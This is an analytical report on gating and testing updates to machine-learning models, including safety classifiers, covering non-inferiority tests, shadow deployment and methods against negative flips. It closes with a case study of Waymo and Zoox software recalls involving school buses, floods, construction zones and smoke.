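The required gain on the target slice should be well above zero, because teams often try several versions and keep the one with the best score. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) found that across five collections of mostly small prediction tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates that scored higher in validation were no better on data set aside from the start. The share was 38% to 64% for gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% for gains above two points. Sunaryono's gate splits the labelled data into three parts and rotates them, using two to choose an update and the third to test it. It accepts an update only if the lower end of the estimated gain exceeds a minimum. At most 1.7% of the updates it accepted were no better on the set-aside data. A gate this strict will also reject some real but small improvements.

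Protected slices need a limit on losses, and here a common rule goes wrong. Many teams release an update unless a test detects significant harm. With that rule, a smaller and noisier test makes release easier. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare three rules, where D is the measured change on a slice, ε is the largest tolerated loss, σ is the standard error and z is about 1.64:

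- the measured loss is within the tolerance: D ≥ −ε
- the test detects no harm: D + zσ ≥ −ε
- the new version is non-inferior: D − zσ ≥ −ε

A non-inferiority test releases an update only if the data show that any drop in performance is smaller than a set tolerance. A weaker rule blocks an update only if the data show a drop larger than the tolerance. If an update lowers performance on a slice by 20 points, the tolerance is five points and the standard error is ten, the weaker rule releases it 56% of the time and the non-inferiority test less than 0.1% of the time.

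Zhang and colleagues also simulated an update that damages one slice slightly more than the tolerance allows, using 512 examples per slice. The table shows how often each rule released it.

| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Measured loss within tolerance | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Non-inferior on every slice | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

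The first row gets worse with more slices because the rule corrects for multiple tests, which makes harm harder to detect. A gate that requires every slice to pass a non-inferiority test needs no such correction. The team can release a harmful update only if the damaged slice passes its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other slices there are. If the team also wants to report which slices got worse, it needs a correction, just as it did when it searched for error slices.

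Testing several candidate versions on the same data also requires a correction for multiple tests. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates without this correction, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% error rate among the candidates reduced that to 3.0%. A team can instead test the candidates in an order fixed in advance and stop at the first failure. If the team repairs a version that failed the gate, it needs fresh test data for the retest.

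*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly retrains a small language model and accepts a new version only if it passes three checks. The new version must solve significantly more of the target tasks than the current one, in a paired test that counts each family of similar tasks once. Its accuracy may fall by at most five points on the test set of any earlier release and by at most two points on a frozen set of general tasks. The two accuracy limits apply to the measured drop, so a version whose true loss is just over a limit could still pass nearly half the time.

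### Slices too small for a verdict

In an experiment on digit images, Zhang and colleagues' procedure kept the old model in every run because there was too little data to show that the new one was safe. This happened even in a follow-up where the new models had higher average accuracy.

A safety team will often be in the same position. To show that recall has fallen by less than two points, it needs 149 harmful examples from the slice and no negative flips among them, by the calculation behind the rule of three. If the two versions disagree on 4% of harmful examples, half in each direction, the team needs about 620 examples for an 80% chance of showing this. Collecting that many would take about two months in a rare language with ten harmful exchanges a day.

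Requiring an update to pass on every slice makes it harder for a harmless update to be accepted. If a harmless update has a 95% chance of passing on each of 20 slices, and the results are independent, it has only a 36% chance of passing on all of them.

The team can write or stage more test examples, though these may be easier than real ones. It can merge similar slices, but this can hide a regression. If recall falls by six points in one language and stays the same in two others, recall on a merged slice with equal samples from each will fall by only two points. The team can also accept a wider tolerance for a small slice, provided someone responsible for the risk agrees before the test.

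If none of these is good enough, the team can keep the old version for that slice and use the new one elsewhere. This is practical when a program can recognise the slice from the input, as it can with most languages. The team could also run both versions and flag an exchange if either does. This catches everything the old version caught, but it produces the false alarms of both and costs more to run. Irankhah and Arif found a similar trade-off when they combined search programs. Keeping all the results from both eliminated negative flips but could double the amount of text. Merging the two rankings without adding text cut negative flips from 97 to 23 in one case, but lowered the net gain from 1,177 questions to 873.

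### Over-blocking

Safety filters typically regress by over-blocking, that is, flagging more harmless inputs. Benign twins are meant to prevent this.

The overall flag rate may not show this. In the running example, the team resets the threshold after retraining so that the classifier flags 0.05% of all traffic, or about 5,000 flags a day. If the false-alarm rate in the rare language rises from 0.05% to 0.5%, false alarms in that language rise from about 50 a day to 500. Because the threshold keeps the total the same, flags in other languages fall by about 450, and the daily report looks the same.

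Over-blocking in a language is much easier to measure than misses. If the new version flags 600 exchanges in ten days of rare-language traffic when the team expects about 500, and reviewers find few harmful ones among the extra 100, the version is over-blocking.

Ordinary traffic contains few of the harmless requests that most resemble harmful ones, so the team should test those separately. The test can use benign twins held out of training and blocked requests that users successfully appealed. The new version may block most questions from nurses who ask about overdoses, and they are too small a group for this to affect the average for any language.

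### Shadow deployment

Before the new version blocks anyone, the team can run it in shadow deployment while the old version still makes the decisions. This gives a good estimate of the overall flag rate, as Anthropic's month-long shadow run did for its final system.

Shadow deployment also makes flips easy to count. Since a filter either flags an exchange or doesn't, every disagreement between the versions is a flip, and reviewers need to label it only to tell whether the update fixed an error or introduced one. Suppose each version flags 5,000 exchanges a day and 4,000 of them are the same. The versions then disagree on 2,000 exchanges, which reviewers can read in a day. Harmless exchanges that only the new version flags are new false alarms, and harmful ones that only the old version flags are new misses. Barring reviewer mistakes, the team learns exactly how the update changed that day's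 errors without reading the other 9,998,000 exchanges.

But reading the exchanges on which the two versions disagree won't uncover harmful exchanges that both miss. A week of traffic also contains only about 70 harmful exchanges in the rare language, so a short run can support only a rough conclusion about recall in that language.

Another limit is that the shadow version never affects the conversation. When the old version blocks a request, the new one doesn't receive the messages that would have followed. When only the new version would have blocked a request, the team can't tell whether the user would have rephrased it, appealed or left. Attackers can't probe a filter that never acts on its decisions, so a month without new attacks is weak evidence of robustness. Driverless cars have the same problem throughout a drive, because the old system's steering determines the new system's next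 input.

For these reasons, after the shadow run, a careful team releases the new version to a small share of users and keeps the old one ready. *The Frontier Must Grow* describes a simple system that records which version each release came from and can switch back to it with a single command.

### Training a new version to avoid flips

A team can also reduce negative flips during training. The method that Yan and colleagues introduced, focal distillation, adds a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs:

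loss = ordinary loss + λ Σᵢ (α + β·rᵢ) × D(newᵢ, oldᵢ)

D is the distance between the two models' outputs on example i, and rᵢ is 1 if the old model classified the example correctly and 0 otherwise. A larger β makes the new model match the old one's outputs mainly where the old one was right. The table shows the results when Yan and colleagues trained the same design twice on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

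| Training of the new model | Error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Imitates the old model everywhere (β = 0) | 31.1% | 3.9% |
| Focal distillation (β = 5) | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Focal distillation (β = 20) | 33.6% | 6.9% |

Focal distillation reduced accuracy more when the new model had extra data to learn from. In another test, the old model trained on half the photographs and the new one on all of them. Focal distillation cut the negative flip rate from 4.0% to 2.9% but raised the error rate from 23.7% to 24.8%. Positive flips must therefore have fallen from about 8.9% to 6.5% of the images. The new model made fewer new mistakes but also corrected fewer old ones, which is a poor trade if the update is meant to correct old mistakes.

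Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, worked with text classifiers whose training data had grown, which is closer to the repair of a safety filter. They start from the old model, fine-tune it on the old and new data together, and then average the parameters of the two versions:

θ = α·θ_old + (1 − α)·θ_new

Setting α = 0 gives the new model, and α = 1 gives the old one. In all but one of the experiments, some intermediate value of α reduced negative flips while keeping the accuracy of an ordinary retrained model. The largest reduction was about threefold. The averaged model takes no longer to run, and trying another value of α requires no further training. The tests used small sets of banking questions, voice-assistant commands and news articles, and the new data contained either more examples of existing classes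 or examples of new ones. A safety team would have to check that averaging doesn't also undo the repair in the rare language.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method for updates that add new classes. The method adds a fixed bonus to the raw scores of the new classes during training and removes it afterwards. To classify an image from an old class correctly, the model has to overcome the bonus, so it learns to separate the old classes from the new ones by a wider margin. But the bonus also means the model needs less evidence from the image to choose a new class, so it learns the new classes less well. To limit this, the method also trains the model to match the correct answers of two other models, the old one and a separate one trained on all the classes in the ordinary way.

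In the ImageNet test, the old model covered 500 classes and the new one had to learn 1,000. ELODI, an earlier method, trains a model to imitate the average of eight new models and the old one.

| Method | Error, old classes | Error, new classes | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28.4% | 37.4% | 9.2% |
| ELODI | 27.3% | 37.0% | 7.6% |
| Margin-preserving training | 24.7% | 40.8% | 6.1% |

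Ricci and colleagues report the error on the old classes and on all classes. Overall error barely changed, from 32.9% to 32.8%. The column for new classes, calculated from the old-class and overall errors, shows that margin-preserving training raised error on the new classes by 3.5 points. That could be a bad trade-off for a filter that is learning to recognise a new type of attack. ELODI prevented fewer flips but did not increase error on the new classes.

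### Predicting flips without labels

If a program could predict negative flips from the models' outputs alone, a team could send those inputs to a reviewer or back to the old version. Yan and colleagues found that images that became negative flips tended to have high uncertainty, but not high enough to separate them clearly from other images. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested more signals on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using five main updates and tasks in multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Some signals, such as confidence, came from one version, and others measured how far the two versions' outputs differed.

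The best signal depended on the task and the update. The new version's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, which are the closest of the three task types to a safety filter's decision. For programming and harder mathematics, measures of how much the update had changed an answer's probability often added useful information. Combining several of these measures rarely beat the best one.

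Confidence also worked far less well without labels. On a set of multiple-choice questions, it had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 when Sheng and Lu considered only questions the old version had answered correctly. On all the questions, the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.63 (0.5 is no better than guessing). This is probably because low confidence marks questions the new version gets wrong, including many that the old version also got wrong. A deployed system has no labels to identify and exclude those questions.

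Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of inputs to the old version. In the three cases they highlight, the better signal caught between 29% and 40% of the negative flips, but using the old version also lost some answers that only the new version got right. Only one case had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or about three of the test's 164 programming problems. Sheng and Lu also chose the signal after seeing the results. A safety team therefore shouldn't rely on such signals to protect users from regressions. The signals may still help to decide which disagreements reviewers should read first when there are too many to read them all.

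## A case from driverless cars: school buses, floods and emergency scenes

Waymo's failures around school buses in 2025 began with a regression in a software release dated 20 August. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's cars did stop, but they also had a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With that change, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the arm was still out.

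This explanation is Waymo's own, from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed to notify NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, of a recall. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. If Waymo tested it on the road during the summer holidays, the test cars would have met few school buses, but the report doesn't describe the testing.

### The fix and what followed

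Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September 2025. Its engineers found the cause in October, the month NHTSA opened an investigation. The company updated every car between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, which needed no further work because they already had the new software.

The violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so its count doesn't depend on Waymo. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a letter from the district listed 19 violations. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that five of them came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that can't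 explain the 20th violation, on 1 December. District police quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025) said the bus had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute. By mid-January 2026 the count was 24.

In November the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The restriction would have taken the cars out of service for about eight hours each school day, but it would have prevented most of the violations whatever their cause.

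The fault behind the recall may not explain every violation. Waymo linked only 12 citations to it. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and the August release can't explain any that came before it. Austin's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told Ekbatani that some cars approached a bus without stopping. That sounds more like a failure to recognise the bus or its signals than a decision to move off again.

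### Data from a car park

In early December 2025 the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed.

In a statement quoted in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo described the work as "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" and said it was reviewing the results. The public record doesn't show whether the company trained on the recordings, so outsiders can't tell whether the recordings contributed to any later improvement or to the later violations.

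Even if Waymo did use the recordings, they could have fixed only part of the problem. Recordings of light patterns help a car recognise that a bus is loading, but they don't change what the car does when it has already stopped for the bus and then calculates that it is blocking the way. Seven buses are also a small sample, however many frames the cars recorded, and a car park has none of the traffic and few of the obstructions of a real stop.

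### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The violation of 12 January 2026 had yet another cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

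Better training data might have made the prompt unnecessary, but it wouldn't have corrected the assistant. Waymo could instead change the procedure, for example by requiring a second person to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. The car would sometimes wait longer than it needed to, which seems a minor drawback.

### Did the remedy work?

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

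Both statements can be true, but neither shows whether the remedy worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, while the period afterwards could include 35 school weeks. Suppose there were 18 violations in the first period and 21 in the second. Then 54% came after the update, even though the weekly rate fell by 70%, from 2 to 0.6. If the fleet was growing, the rate per mile would have fallen even more. But a car can break the law without getting a citation, particularly where buses have no cameras. To judge the remedy, outsiders would need to know how many violations there were and how many school buses the cars met, both before and after the update.

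### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It slowed down and drove into the water, and the flood swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026). Nobody was hurt.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company states that the car had detected water that was potentially too deep to cross. The main fault was therefore in how the car responded, so training on more pictures of floods wouldn't by itself make it stop, though practice in closed-loop simulation might. The car may also have misjudged the depth, which would be a failure of perception, but we can't tell from the filing.

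Waymo's first remedy was an operating rule, which it began applying on the day of the accident. It used weather controls and map changes to restrict service when and where fast roads were likely to flood. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall in May. That month it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The restrictions apparently hadn't covered every flood, but they took effect within hours, faster than any retraining could have.

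### Freeway construction zones

Six Waymos drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways in April 2026, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. All the cars run much the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next will probably mishandle it too.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles. In it, Waymo says the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs. It says the Bay Area cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. That wording leaves open whether the company needed new training data, a new rule for weighing hazards, or both.

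Waymo suspended freeway driving, began updating the cars on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. The update helped the cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made the cars slow down if they might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and the help that remote staff could give. Making all these changes at once is sensible when lives are at risk, but it makes it harder to tell which change worked.

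On 5 November three Waymos entered another active construction zone, on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company says the encounters on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions.

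Chang and colleagues argue for repairing whole groups of failures, but a group can be defined too narrowly, and the second November incident may be an example. The June update improved a car's response to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The patrol cars were slowing ordinary traffic, and no public account places them in a construction zone.

### Smoke at a fire scene

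Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, recalled 105 vehicles in July 2026 after one drove into heavy smoke at a fire in Las Vegas on 20 June. The car was empty, and nobody had put out cones yet. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, and a remote employee told it to reverse, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. No one was hurt.

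Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Zoox's update improves both the detection of heavy smoke and the response to it. Outsiders can't tell which of the two had failed without knowing what the car detected before it entered.

| Failure | Recognition | Planned response or operating procedure |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, the recalled fault | Cars were stopped or stopping | Moved off to avoid blocking the bus |
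| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Car sought confirmation | Remote assistant gave the wrong answer |
| Flooded road | Car detected the water, perhaps not its depth | Slowed instead of stopping |
| Phoenix ramp closures | Cars did not recognise the signs | Waymo also improved its information about closures |
| Bay Area construction, May 2026 | Possibly failed | Possibly gave other hazards too much priority |
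| Bay Area construction, November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Smoke | Possibly failed | Possibly failed |

New images would clearly have helped in only one of the seven cases, the Phoenix closures. Even there, a correct list of planned closures could have kept the cars away without retraining.

### The dispute over edge cases

Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the first publicised school-bus incident an "edge case" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Eight months later, on 8 July 2026, the regulator NHTSA (2026) sent developers an open letter about driverless cars that had entered emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and cones. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote, "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". He called the inability to handle them a "functional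 insufficiency" and told developers to concentrate their resources on fixing it.

The letter praises the potential of driverless cars to reduce human error, and NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* lists rules that the agency is relaxing to help the industry. Human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can face fines or jail, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) notes that the penalty for a driverless-car company that failed to comply was uncertain.

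Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge rarity by one driver's experience or a whole fleet's. If a kind of emergency scene comes up once in a million miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet it once a century. Waymo's fleet, which was already driving 2 million miles a week in 2025, would meet it about twice a week. Morrison has the better argument, since developers have long known about fire engines and police cordons and can prepare for them before launch.

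### Low crash rates and repeated failures

Waymo's overall safety record is strong. In December 2025 the company claimed that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR adds that independent analyses by Ars Technica, a technology news site, and the newsletter *Understanding AI* supported Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. By November 2026 Waymo put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 95%, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

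These figures can be right even if the cars handle school buses badly. A crash rate averages over every mile, and nearly all miles are ordinary driving. Suppose human drivers would have caused 100 serious crashes over a certain distance and Waymo's cars caused 9. If the school-bus fault caused one more crash, which killed a child, the reduction would only fall from 91% to 90%.

Most of the failures also don't appear in crash statistics, because nobody was hit. If 24 passes produced no collision, the chance of a collision on each pass could still be as high as about 12%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The true risk is probably far lower, since the cars can still detect and avoid pedestrians while they pass a bus. Waymo said its cars had proceeded cautiously when no one was present. But children were visible in seven of the videos, according to The Independent, and the district's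 letter describes a car that passed while a student was still in the road.

Accident totals can also make a fleet look more dangerous when its driving is getting safer. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

It is harder to tell whether Waymo does better than people around school buses specifically. The company says it does, and that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. Human drivers in Austin pass stopped buses a little over 7,000 times a year. An opinion article, School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, divides the violations by the number of vehicles and finds 65 times as many per Waymo as per ordinary vehicle. But a taxi spends far more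 of the day on the road than a private car. If each Waymo drove ten times as far, the ratio per mile would be about 6.5. The fairest comparison would divide violations by the number of stopped buses each group encountered, but neither side has given those figures.

### What expansion does to rare events

Waymo opened its service to the public in 2020 in Phoenix, a desert city, but the car that the flood swept away was in San Antonio. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week in dry cities and meets a flooded road once every 10 million miles, or once every five weeks. It then moves a quarter of its driving to a city where it meets one every 500,000 miles. The fleet will meet an average of 1.15 flooded roads a week, nearly six times as many as before, although its total mileage hasn't changed. About 87% of them will be in the new city, so a failure rate averaged over the old cities would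 have been a poor guide to the risk.

New kinds of road have the same effect. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, when Mawakana acknowledged that "the edge cases are different" there. Five months later, its cars were driving into freeway construction zones. Waymo returned to freeways after the June update and in August expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The November failures show that any improvement from the update was too small for the amount of freeway driving that followed. They don't prove that the update had no effect, because more freeway driving would bring more encounters with construction.
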